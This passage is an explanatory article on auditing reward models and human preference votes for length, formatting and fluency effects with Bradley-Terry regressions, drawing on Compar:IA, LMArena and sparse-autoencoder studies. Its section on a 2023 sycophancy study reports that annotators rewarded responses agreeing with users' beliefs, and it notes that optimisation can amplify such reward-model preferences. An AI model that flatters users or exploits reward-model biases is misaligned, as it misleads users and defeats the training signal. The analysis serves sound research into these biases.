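# Auditing reward models for length and fluency bias with feature-based models of pairwise choice

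## Pairwise choices, reward models and what a coefficient means

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, an estimate of how well people would like that response. Developers use reward models to train chatbots. The language model (the network that writes the text) produces responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that it writes high-scoring responses more often. The reward model is itself trained on human choices between two responses. Those choices come without reasons, so the network may learn to score properties of text that merely accompany good answers, or that readers like more than they should. Length and fluency are the properties most often suspected. Length bias is a reward for extra words beyond what they add to the quality of the answer, and fluency bias is the same kind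 of excess reward for smooth, confident or familiar wording.

An audit of a reward model aims to find which properties of a response raise its score, and by how much. One way to do this is to measure a few features of both responses in each pair, such as word count or the number of bold phrases, and regress people's choices on the differences. Running the same regression on the reward model's scores gives a second set of coefficients to compare with the first. Both regressions use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that goes back to work on chess tournaments in the late 1920s. In both, it is easy to mistake a coefficient for a bias.

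### From votes to a reward score

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label showing which one was chosen. Companies pay annotators to choose under written guidelines, and some use another language model instead. Public "arenas" collect choices from volunteers. On Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, a user submits a prompt, sees the answers of two anonymous chatbots side by side, continues the conversation if they wish, and then votes for one or declares a tie. The site names the chatbots only after the vote (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, *What Wins a Vote?*, 2026).

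The case for asking people to choose between two items, instead of scoring each out of ten, is older than computing. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) recommended pairs for judgements of taste, smell, colour and sound, where no natural measuring scale exists and people judge more easily with only a few samples at a time. Written answers pose a similar problem, since one reader's seven may be another reader's nine. But a choice carries very little information, because it doesn't record how much better the winner was, or why.

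Write r(x, y) for the score that a reward model gives to response y on prompt x. The reward margin of a pair is the score of response A minus the score of response B. In the standard training method, each preference pair contributes a loss of

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid or logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2 points, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss. A pair has more influence on this adjustment the more probability the network gave to the rejected response, which is 0.5 at equal scores and 0.12 when the chosen response leads by 2. Nothing in the formula refers to accuracy or helpfulness. If annotators picked the longer response in 60% of pairs, a network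 could lower its loss somewhat by rewarding length alone. Training favors keeping some of that reward whenever length still helps to predict the label after accounting for everything else the network has extracted from the text.

The finished reward model then stands in for the annotators. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, the training algorithm looks for the language model with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from its starting behaviour. If τ is the weight of that penalty, the ideal solution writes each response with a probability proportional to

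p_start(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / τ ).

If two responses were equally probable at the start and their scores differ by 0.6, the optimised language model writes the higher-scoring one 1.8 times as often as the other when τ = 1, and about 400 times as often when τ = 0.1. Real training runs stop short of this optimum, so the second figure is roughly an upper limit, but it shows why auditors care about modest preferences in a reward model, which can become strong preferences in the chatbot.

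### The Bradley-Terry model

The loss above has a history. The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor a positive strength π and makes the probability of a win equal to that competitor's share of the two strengths:

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B).

With strengths of 3 and 1, A wins 75% of the time. The odds of a win are the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing, here 3 to 1, which is simply π_A / π_B. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference. If s = log π, then the log-odds that A beats B equal s_A − s_B, and

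P(A beats B) = σ( s_A − s_B ).

When the reward score r replaces s, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to the annotator's choice. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding likelihood for language models acting as judges, and notes that the data determine the strengths only up to a global shift. Adding 5 to every strength, for example, leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predictions stay the same.

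*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects many arguments that lead to this formula. A particularly simple one, which the paper traces to I. J. Good in 1955, requires odds to multiply along a chain. If A beats B at 2 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. This requirement alone implies that the log-odds equal one strength minus another. Real choices can violate it. Qian and colleagues show that language-model judges often prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a cycle that no set of strengths can reproduce. A reward model cannot represent such a cycle either, because it gives each response one score.

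The logistic curve is more of a convention. The main alternative, the Thurstone-Mosteller model, uses the normal curve, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the two usually fit very similarly. Yamasaki (2026) argues in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* that any curve fixed in advance may be wrong, and estimates the curve from the data along with the strengths. Most audits keep the logistic curve because its coefficients convert directly into odds.

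Ernst Zermelo worked out the Bradley-Terry model in the late 1920s for chess tournaments, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In an example from their paper, two judges compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, each making five comparisons for every pair of diets. The first judge chose the first diet once in ten comparisons, and the second judge chose it seven times in ten. Pooled, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 times, which looks close to indifference. Bradley traced the differences in the data mainly to the judges' disagreement. Reward models usually learn from the pooled choices of many people, so a weak average preference in the data may conceal strong, opposing preferences.

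### From strengths to features

Chess players meet many opponents, which is what lets an analyst estimate a strength for each of them. A chatbot's response typically appears in one pair and never again. The way around this is to stop estimating a separate strength for every response and to build the strength from measurable properties:

s(x, y) = a(x) + β₁ f₁(x, y) + β₂ f₂(x, y) + …

Here f₁ might be the word count and f₂ a fluency score, while a(x) collects everything that depends on the prompt alone. Subtract the strength of B from the strength of A, and a(x) disappears:

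P(A beats B) = σ( β₁ Δf₁ + β₂ Δf₂ + … ).

Each Δf is a feature difference, the amount of the property in response A minus the amount in response B. Each β is a feature coefficient, the estimated change in log-odds per unit of feature difference. An analyst estimates the β values by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the observed choices most probable. In practice this is an ordinary logistic regression on the differences.

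Several people arrived at this step separately. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry on the model credits A. Springall with a version in which each log-strength is a weighted sum of measured variables. In economics, Daniel McFadden took the same step to predict how people would travel to work, drawing on the psychologists Louis Thurstone and Duncan Luce. *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (McFadden, 1972) circulated as a working paper before its publication in 1974. His conditional logit handles any number of options, and with two it reduces to the feature version of Bradley-Terry. His features were things like the time and cost of a journey by car or bus.

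McFadden also reinterpreted the randomness in the formula. According to the Nobel Prize (2000) background paper on his work, the psychological tradition treats choice as inherently probabilistic. McFadden assumed that each person takes the option with the highest utility, and that the choice looks random to the analyst, who has measured only some of what matters. His interpretation is more useful for an audit because it puts everything the analyst left out, including most of what makes an answer correct or helpful, in an unmeasured remainder. The logit formula assumes that this remainder is unrelated to the measured features. Where longer answers also tend to be more correct, the assumption fails and the length coefficient includes part of the effect of correctness, a problem statisticians call confounding.

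The main advantage of comparing responses within a prompt is that a(x) cancels. A prompt's difficulty, dullness or subject cannot by itself favour A over B when both responses answer the same prompt. Zilinskas and colleagues note that the topic alone cannot predict which side wins. The chooser's general leniency or harshness also cancels, because it applies equally to both responses. Khakieconomics' *A simple model of choice* (2019) states the general rule that adding a constant to the utility of every option leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

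The prompt's influence on a coefficient does not cancel. If readers want detail in explanations and brevity in translations, the length coefficient differs between the two kinds of prompt, and a single coefficient for both is an average that depends on the mix of prompts in the data. Because a reward model's training loss depends only on margins, the network could add 10 points to every response on one prompt and nothing on another without changing its loss. Comparing raw scores across prompts is therefore risky, so audits use reward margins.

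### Reading a coefficient

Suppose a regression on human choices gives length a coefficient of 0.4 per 100 words. Response A is 150 words longer than response B, and the two are equal on every other measured feature. The log-odds in favour of A are 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. The odds are e^0.6, or about 1.82 to 1, and the probability that A wins is σ(0.6), about 65%.

Now suppose B is one standard deviation more fluent than A, and fluency has a coefficient of 0.3 per standard deviation. The log-odds drop to 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, and A's chance of winning falls to 57%. A second standard deviation of fluency would lower it to 50%. Because length has a coefficient of 0.4 per hundred words, one standard deviation of fluency offsets 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 hundred words, or 75 words.

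Researchers often report such results as a change in win odds. A coefficient of 0.3 multiplies the odds by e^0.3 ≈ 1.35, which they write as "+35% win odds". This is easy to misread as a rise of 35 percentage points in the chance of winning. The coefficient raises a 50% chance to about 57%, and a 90% chance to only about 92%.

Standardising means dividing a feature difference by its standard deviation across the data, so that one unit becomes a typical-sized gap between two responses. Some analysts also subtract the mean. Standardising allows comparison between features that have no common unit, such as words and fluency scores. It leaves the fitted probabilities unchanged but makes the coefficient depend on which pairs are in the dataset. For example, readers in two datasets may respond to an extra word in the same way, with the same coefficient of 0.4 per 100 words, and still have different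 standardised coefficients. If length differences have a standard deviation of 250 words, the standardised coefficient is 1.0, so a difference of one standard deviation raises the odds of winning by 172%. If the responses are all about the same length, with a standard deviation of 50 words, the coefficient is 0.2 and the increase is 22%.

The size of a coefficient also depends on which difference is standardised. Zilinskas and colleagues standardise the raw difference between two responses, and warn that their coefficients are not numerically comparable with those from an earlier analysis of LMArena, a large English-language counterpart, which standardised a relative difference. For example, the raw difference is 150 words both between responses of 200 and 350 words and between responses of 1,000 and 1,150 words, but it is 27% of the combined length in the first pair and 7% in the second.

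The econometrics chapter *Multiple Choice* explains that multiplying every utility by the same positive number changes no choice, so the scale of the coefficients has no meaning of its own. In a logit model, the amount of unexplained variation sets the scale of the log-odds. If a second group of readers had the same tastes but voted carelessly, their coefficients for length and fluency might shrink by half, to 0.2 and 0.15. These readers would still trade 75 words for one standard deviation of fluency, so the smaller coefficients wouldn't mean that they care half as much about length. Reward margins are on another scale again, so when an auditor compares a reward model with people, ratios between coefficients are safer to compare than their absolute sizes.

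Finally, the formula adds up the features' effects, but the effect of one feature on people's choices may depend on the others. Bradley and Abdalla El-Helbawy analysed an example in 1976, a consumer test of eight coffees that combined two brew strengths, two roast colours and two brands. Tasters made 26 choices on each of the 28 possible pairs. In a fit that simply adds the three factors, brand hardly matters, with odds of 1.02 to 1 between otherwise identical coffees of the two brands. A fuller fit lets each factor change the effect of the others. In that fit, tasters favour the first brand at one brew strength, at odds of roughly 1.4 or 1.6 to 1 depending on the roast, and the second brand at the other strength, by about the same amount. The additive coefficient of nearly zero was a correct average of these opposite preferences. An auditor can look for such interactions by adding products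 of feature differences to the regression, or by fitting separate coefficients for different kinds of prompt.

### Prediction, cause and bias

People who report a positive length coefficient tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence: that length predicts choices, that length causes choices, and that the weight on length is a bias.

The regression shows that word counts can predict the winner more often than chance, at least for pairs like those in the data. That is enough for some purposes, such as forecasting votes, but a model can predict well without correctly explaining why people choose. McFadden gives an example in his retrospective for ACCESS Magazine. Before the BART rail system opened in the San Francisco Bay Area, the official forecast was that it would carry about 15% of work trips. His team surveyed individual travellers, fitted a choice model to the attributes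 of their options, and forecast 6.3%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. Yet McFadden wrote that to some extent they had been "right for the wrong reasons". They had overestimated how far people would walk to a station and how much they would use buses once the trains were running. A planner who took the accurate total as proof that the walking coefficient was correct would have built the wrong feeder services.

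Length makes people favor a response if more people would choose it after somebody lengthened it without changing its content. Observed votes alone cannot show this, because nobody varied the length independently of the content, and the chatbots that write longer responses may also give better-informed answers. Zilinskas and colleagues raise the same problem for formatting. Bold text and lists may sway users independently of content, or stronger chatbots may produce clearer structure as part of a better answer. Either would produce a positive coefficient, and they conclude that distinguishing the two requires an experiment that varies the presentation and holds the content fixed. An auditor can do this with a reward model by rewriting a response and scoring it again within seconds, but an experiment on people requires new votes.

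A causal effect of length is not necessarily a bias. Suppose an experiment confirmed that adding 100 words raises the log-odds of winning by 0.4. If the added words supplied a missing step in a proof or a warning about a drug interaction, readers were right to prefer the longer version. Calling any part of the 0.4 a bias requires a standard for what ought to count, which the choice data do not contain. The standard might be a developer's written guidelines, a set of verified answers, or the judgment of experts who check each claim. If such experts judged that the extra 100 words justified an increase of 0.25 in the log-odds, the length bias would be the remaining 0.15, and it would be zero if they judged the full 0.4 justified.

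By this standard, a length coefficient of zero can also be a bias. When a prompt asks for a one-sentence answer, extra words make a response worse, so the coefficient should be negative. A reward model with a coefficient of zero on such prompts would score long answers too high.

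## Human votes in a French chatbot arena

Longer answers tend to contain more bold text and more lists, so the coefficient for any one of these features depends on which of the others the analyst has measured. Zilinskas and colleagues examined this dependence using 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA. They chose thirteen features beforehand, added them in stages and compared the coefficients across stages.

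### The votes and the text

*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a free site that anyone can use without an account after ticking a consent box. Schools and universities use it widely, and about a third of the prompts concern science, technology or education, so the voters are not a representative sample of the French public. Because there are no accounts, the published data has no user identifiers, and an analyst cannot tell whether forty votes came from forty people or from one. The study's confidence intervals treat every vote as independent, so they may be somewhat too narrow.

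Zilinskas and colleagues dropped ties and kept one vote per conversation. The site chose both chatbots at random in 72% of the pairs, and the user picked them in 19%. Response A won 49.94% of the time, so screen position made no visible difference.

In 11% of the conversations, the user voted and then carried on chatting. A word count for the whole conversation would include text written after the vote, so the researchers joined together each chatbot's messages up to the vote and measured only those. They also removed hidden reasoning that some chatbots had left between special tags.

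Five of the thirteen features count formatting: headers, list items, bold phrases, code blocks and emoji. One is length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The other seven describe the language: three readability formulas, two measures of vocabulary variety, the average sentence length and the share of long sentences. Some responses lack some of the language measures (one needs at least 50 words), so the fits with all thirteen features use 127,092 votes, while the fits with formatting alone use 137,113.

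### Two regressions from 2024

The method comes from work on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that gives a chatbot 805 instructions and uses a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to compare each answer with that of a fixed baseline chatbot. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that one GPT-4 version's win rate was 22.9% when they told it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences with three terms: which chatbot wrote the answer, how difficult the instruction was, and the length difference, passed through a curve that flattens out for large gaps. They then set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate, as if both answers had been equally long. This changed the two win rates to 41.9% and 51.6%, and raised the benchmark's rank correlation with a leaderboard of human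 votes from 0.94 to 0.98. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports a length-controlled win rate that still moved between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed.

That leaderboard was Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena, and LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied the adjustment to its votes. The regression has one term for each chatbot and four style features: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. Each feature is the difference between the two responses divided by their sum. Length had the largest style coefficient, 0.249 per standard deviation, which corresponds to 28% higher odds of winning. The three formatting coefficients were all below 0.04. The coefficient for bold text was 0.056 without length in the regression and 0.019 with it. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini dropped from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus climbed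 from 16th to 10th. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji and the emotional tone of the answer as controls. Style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026).

### A term for every chatbot

Zilinskas and colleagues kept LMSYS's structure. Their regression is the feature version of the Bradley-Terry model with a strength added for each of the 116 chatbots that had at least 100 votes:

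P(A beats B) = σ( m_A − m_B + β₁ Δf₁ + … + β₁₃ Δf₁₃ ).

Here m_A is the strength of the chatbot that wrote response A, whatever the prompt, and each β is a feature coefficient as before.

Suppose chatbot X knows more than chatbot Y and also puts its key terms in bold. X beats Y most of the time, and the winning answers have more bold text. A regression without the m terms would give bold a positive coefficient even if no reader cared about it. With them, m_X − m_Y accounts for X's usual advantage, and the bold coefficient depends on whether X does better than usual against Y when it uses more bold than usual.

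Adding the chatbot terms made a large difference on Compar:IA. With all the features included, one standard deviation of extra bold text went with 29.1% higher odds of winning before the chatbot terms were added and 11.0% higher odds after. The coefficient for average sentence length fell from +23.7% to +2.3%, so nearly all of that pattern came from some chatbots writing longer sentences and also being more popular. The coefficient for vocabulary variety fell from +32.3% to +16.8%. Chatbots do differ consistently in vocabulary variety. Kendro and Maloney (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, measured more varied vocabulary in ChatGPT-4.5's texts than in those of older ChatGPT models, although its texts were shorter.

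The chatbot terms adjust only for what stays constant about each chatbot. If a chatbot uses more bold on the prompts it handles best, the bold coefficient still includes part of the effect of its better answers. Giving each chatbot a single strength is also a simplification. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. This effect tended to be stronger when the two models' answers were more alike in wording and formatting. Perhaps readers who see two near-copies decide on the few details that differ. If so, a given feature difference would affect votes on such pairs more than a pooled coefficient suggests.

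### Bold text under successive controls

The table shows the change in win odds per standard deviation of each formatting feature. All three columns include the chatbot terms.

| Feature | Fitted alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
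| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

When bold is the only feature in the regression, its coefficient also includes any effect of headers and lists, because the three tend to appear together. When all three are included, the bold coefficient falls from +27.0% to +19.0%, and the header and list coefficients fall by about 60%. Adding length and language lowers the bold coefficient further, to +11.0%, with a 95% interval from 8.8% to 13.6%.

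The last two columns come from different sets of votes, but the change of sample does not explain any of the drop. On the 127,092 votes with complete measurements, the formatting-only estimate for bold is +20.4%, slightly higher than on the full set of votes. Between otherwise equal responses, one standard deviation of extra bold goes with a 54.6% chance of winning in the formatting-only fit and a 52.6% chance in the full fit. Neither number is the effect of bold text, because nobody measured correctness and the answers may differ in it. In the formatting-only fit, they may also differ in length and vocabulary, which the full fit controls for.

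Zilinskas and colleagues also checked whether formatting features affect each other, for instance whether bold matters more in an answer with headings. They added all ten products of two formatting features, and none stayed significant after correction for the number of tests. The kind of task seems to matter more. Code blocks have a coefficient near zero overall, but the estimate is +13.1% for coding requests and −6.1% for writing requests. As with the coffee brands, opposite effects average out to nearly nothing. Bold is positive for eight of nine kinds of task and negative for translation (−11.8%, with an interval that includes zero), where emphasis is of little use. These splits are rough because keyword rules assigned the tasks, nobody has validated the rules on these data, and about a third of the prompts fell into "other". LMArena, now called Arena, had a related problem with answers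 based on web search. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, style had different effects there than in ordinary chat, and in August 2025 the company made the unadjusted ranking the default for search.

### Length and vocabulary

Length has a coefficient of +8.3% in the full regression, with an interval from 5.7% to 10.6%. LMArena's figure is higher, at +28%, but it refers to relative differences in length, while this one refers to raw differences. The estimate falls to +5.0% when only randomly drawn pairs are used. *RSI Arena*, which applied LMArena's four style features to its own votes, reports length coefficients of 0.169 in one stage of voting and 0.394 in another, or +18% and +48% win odds. The intervals for these two coefficients overlap, so the difference may be partly noise.

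Another reason length may contribute more than the 8.3% is the way researchers measure vocabulary. The simplest measure is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It falls as a text gets longer, even if the style stays the same, because common words and the words of the topic are repeated. For example, a 100-word answer with 70 different words has a ratio of 0.70. If the writer continues in the same way to 400 words, the answer might contain 180 different words, and the ratio would drop to 0.45 even though the vocabulary is no poorer.

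In the full regression, this raw ratio has a coefficient of −26.3%, probably because it is partly an inverse measure of length, not because voters dislike varied vocabulary. If so, the regression has split one association between two features. Suppose a response that is one standard deviation longer also has a ratio half a standard deviation lower. The length coefficient multiplies its win odds by 1.083, and the lower ratio multiplies them by 1/√0.737, or about 1.16. The combined increase is 26%, three times the increase from the length coefficient alone. The half standard deviation is hypothetical, but the study reports that the length coefficient shrinks substantially when the language features are added.

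The moving-average type-token ratio, or MATTR, uses a fixed amount of text so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. It calculates the ratio for words 1 to 50, then words 2 to 51, and so on to the end, and averages the results. On Compar:IA the rank correlation between MATTR and length is only 0.05, and the MATTR coefficient is +16.8%, with an interval from 14.9% to 18.9%. The raw ratio, which also measures vocabulary variety, has a negative coefficient in the same regression, so an auditor who had included only that measure could have concluded that people prefer repetitive writing.

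The MATTR result held up in three checks. A different length-resistant measure gives +12.7%, leaving out function words such as "le" and "de" gives +11.7%, and leaving out capitalised words, as a rough way of excluding names, gives +13.3%. It is less clear what readers are responding to, because an answer full of specific technical terms also has a varied vocabulary, and readers may value the specifics. Zilinskas and colleagues avoid the word "richness" for this reason.

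Readability adds little. Of the three formulas, the one designed for French has a coefficient of −0.8% and the Flesch-Kincaid grade has one of −3.7%, and neither is significant. Coleman-Liau has a coefficient of +3.4%, but the three formulas overlap too much to single one out. Two of them also use weights calibrated on English. A larger share of long sentences goes with slightly lower odds (−3.6%). None of these is a good measure of fluency. An earlier version of the analysis included pseudo-perplexity, a language model's estimate of how predictable the wording is, which added nothing beyond length and readability. The researchers did not recompute it for the current data, so the study leaves open whether these voters reward fluent text.

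Length and the language features together barely improve the prediction of individual votes. With only the chatbot terms and formatting, the regression picks the winner in 63.5% of pairs. Adding length raises this to 63.7%, and adding the language features raises it to 64.2%. All three figures come from the same votes the researchers used to fit the regression. With over 100,000 votes, a feature's coefficient can be clearly different from zero even if the feature helps predict very few of them.

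### One turn or several

Most users voted after one exchange, and 11.3% voted after two or more. Zilinskas and colleagues let every coefficient differ between the two groups. In the full regression, the effect of bold drops from +15.8% after one exchange to +3.1% after two or more, and the effect of headers drops from +8.6% to +3.5%. The effects of length (+10.9% to +7.7%) and MATTR (+16.2% to +13.7%) change less, and those changes are not significant after correction.

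The researchers suggest that bold text and headings help a reader find the main points, and that they may matter more when the reader has little else to go on. After several turns, the voter has also seen how each chatbot follows instructions and responds to corrections. In studies of learning materials, such formatting helps people learn on average. The closest thing to a test of the researchers' idea is a meta-analysis they cite, which found no difference in this benefit by how much the learner already knew. Users also chose whether to continue a conversation. Those who did may have had harder problems or more patience, or may have disliked both first answers, and any of these could change how much formatting matters. If the researchers' explanation is right, randomly adding or removing bold text should change votes more after one turn than after several.

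### What adjustment does to the ranking

Once the regression includes the features, the m terms rank the chatbots as if their measured presentation were equal. The overall order changes only moderately, and ratings with and without formatting control correlate at 0.985, but individual chatbots can move many places. When the regression controls only for formatting, Mistral Large (the 2512 version) falls from 3rd to 24th place and GPT-5.3 rises from 45th to 27th. With all thirteen features, 36 of the 116 chatbots move by ten places or more, and gpt-oss-120b drops by 48.

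Compar:IA's public leaderboard applies its own style control by default. On 27 July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th, which looks like a correction to anyone who expects GPT-5.3 to be the better chatbot. It also moved Gemini 3.1 Pro down from 15th to 27th, fifteen places behind the older and smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, puts 3.1 Pro well ahead of 2.5 Flash, at 154.9 against 140.3.

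Zilinskas and colleagues compared the chatbot rankings with seven capability benchmarks that involve no arena votes. Formatting control lowers the rank correlation on all seven. Full control lowers it on six, and the exception, a coding test, covers only ten of the chatbots. For the 38 chatbots that also appear in the Epoch index, the correlation is 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after formatting control and 0.635 after full control. If formatting and length only distracted voters from substance, removing their influence should have raised these correlations.

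Seven results go in the same direction, but they are far from independent because the benchmarks share many of the same chatbots, and every interval for the change includes zero. The comparison also leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which moved most on the public leaderboard, because the Epoch index had no matching entries for them. Agreement with LMArena's rankings, which also come from human votes, rises slightly after formatting control, again within the margin of error. So there is no evidence that adjustment makes the ranking a better measure of capability, and not enough to conclude that it makes the ranking worse. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side.

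### Two readings of the length coefficient

The +8.3% may mean that some voters reward long answers for looking thorough, without checking whether the extra text tells them anything. In that case, the adjustment removes an error from the ranking. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) makes this reading plausible. In Scale AI's arena, users watch both answers load, and a regression that controls for length, formatting and loading time gives slower answers a positive coefficient, even though hardly anyone wants to wait. Scale AI suggests that users may take the delay as a sign of deeper thinking, but it also allows that some unmeasured difference between the answers could explain the result.

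The other reading is that longer answers more often contain what the user needed. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where an answer with its steps written out is both longer and more likely to be right. Subtracting the influence of length would then penalise a chatbot for including those steps. The Compar:IA data offer some support for this reading. The length coefficient is +44.6% among pairs of shorter answers and +6.3% among pairs of longer ones. This difference would be expected if short answers often leave out something important and long ones usually don't. It could also arise if voters notice a difference in length more easily between two short answers.

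Each reading may be true of some votes, in which case the 8.3% mixes the two in unknown proportions. The chatbot terms don't separate the two readings either, because the same chatbot may give a long, complete answer to one prompt and a short, incomplete answer to the next. An experiment that changes only the presentation is simple for bold text but harder for length, because cutting 200 words from an answer usually removes some of its content.

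## Preference features discovered in seven human-feedback datasets

The researchers who studied Compar:IA chose their thirteen features in advance. If voters also cared about humour, or about whether a chatbot refused a request, those preferences went unmeasured. To widen the list, researchers can use a language model to label qualities that word counts can't measure, such as empathy, or an algorithm to search the response pairs for features that nobody listed.

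### Twenty-three features labelled by GPT-4

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied whether human choices reward sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. They sampled 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. They used GPT-4 to compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. Each feature difference is +1, −1 or 0, depending on which response has more of the feature.

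The regression is the feature version of the Bradley-Terry model with a Laplace prior on each coefficient, centred on 0 with scale 0.01. The prior has a sharp peak at zero, so it pulls weak coefficients towards zero. A coefficient of 0.24 carries a penalty of 0.24 / 0.01 = 24 units of log-likelihood, which can only be offset if the feature improves the predictions for thousands of pairs.

On pairs held out from the fit, the 23 features predicted the human choice 71.3% of the time. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, was right about 72% of the time. Even the strongest feature, with a coefficient of 0.24, raised a response's probability of winning only from 50% to 56%. The effects add up, however, so a response with five such features in its favour would win σ(5 × 0.24), or 77%, of the time.

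Sharma and colleagues found that agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response annotators preferred in every variant of their analysis, though it did not always rank first. Truthfulness also raised a response's chance of being preferred. A reward model trained on these choices could therefore learn to reward both truthfulness and agreement with the user.

The 71.3% may overstate how well the individual features explain the annotators' choices. GPT-4 read both responses in full and may have marked the one it preferred overall as more truthful, more relevant and more engaging. If so, the regression would predict well because GPT-4's overall preferences resemble the annotators', and the relative sizes of the 23 coefficients would mean less than they appear to.

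### A sparse autoencoder on response differences

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) started from embeddings rather than a list of features drawn up in advance. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each response's embedding had 1,536 numbers. Subtracting the embedding of response B from that of response A gives a record of how they differ, but none of the 1,536 numbers means anything on its own.

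A sparse autoencoder turns such a record into a few reusable parts. It is a small network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. The one used here stores 32 fixed patterns, d₁ to d₃₂, each of them a list of 1,536 numbers, and approximates every difference with about four of them. For one pair, the result might be

e_A − e_B ≈ 2.1 d₄ − 0.9 d₁₁ + 0.6 d₁₇ + 0.4 d₃₀,

with the other 28 weights at zero. Training adjusts the patterns, and the rule for choosing the weights, until the approximations come as close as possible to the true differences. With only four patterns to spend on each pair, the network does best by storing differences that recur across many pairs, such as a refusal on one side and an answer on the other. The weights then serve as the feature differences in a regression. A positive weight means that A has more of the feature, and a negative one that B has more.

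Most sparse autoencoders discard negative weights. Movva and colleagues kept them because discarding them produced duplicate features, such as one for "A refuses" and another for "B refuses". On average, a language model could find a description that passed their test for 19.6 of the 32 autoencoder features, compared with 4.9 of 32 principal components, an older way of summarising numerical data. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes training autoencoders on the internal layers of a preference model with 7 billion parameters, whereas Movva and colleagues work from text embeddings and need no reward model.

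The features come without names. To name one, GPT-5 read five pairs with very high weights on it and described how the two responses in each pair differed. A smaller model then used only this description to mark which response fitted it better in each of 300 new pairs. The researchers kept the name if these marks correlated significantly with the feature's weights.

This is a fairly lenient test. With 300 pairs and a correction for 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. The average was 0.33, which accounts for only 11% of the variation in a feature's weights (0.33² ≈ 0.11), so a name only roughly describes what the regression measures. For example, one Reddit feature described as "provides long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" goes with a much higher chance of winning, while another described as "provides detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations"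 goes with a lower one. An auditor who read only one of these descriptions would draw the wrong general conclusion about detail. Movva and colleagues advise treating descriptions as a starting point and reading pairs with a range of weights.

### What the pairs can measure

The method has found these features without using any human choices. Movva and colleagues call them measurable preferences, meaning properties that differ between the two responses often enough for people's choices to reveal a preference. If both responses to every prompt took a secular view, or both took a religious one, the dataset could not be used to measure annotators' preference between the two views, however strong it was. Expressed preferences are the features that predict which response people chose.

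When the odds are near even, the standard error of a regression coefficient is roughly 2 / √(Σ Δf²), where Δf is the difference in the feature between the two responses and the sum runs over all pairs. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, and the responses differ by one unit of some feature in 1,000 of them. The standard error is then 2 / √1000, or 0.06, and a true coefficient of 0.3 is easy to detect. If they differ in only ten pairs, the standard error is 0.63, and the same coefficient would usually go undetected. An analyst could therefore find no significant effect either because people are indifferent to the feature or because the responses rarely differ in it.

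The features found in a dataset depend heavily on how developers generate the responses, as PRISM and Community Alignment show. Annotators for both datasets received the same instruction, to start a conversation about values. In PRISM, 21 language models wrote the responses, and the features concern style, tone and whether the model answered at all. In Community Alignment, one language model, instructed to express diverse values, wrote four responses to each prompt. The features in this dataset concern content, such as environmental issues, social justice, or practical steps rather than advice about mindset. Before paying annotators, anyone building such a dataset can run this part of the analysis to check whether the response pairs vary in the intended ways.

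### From features to choices

The last step is a logistic regression for each feature, with the difference in word count as a control:

P(A beats B) = σ( α + β z + γ · word-count difference ).

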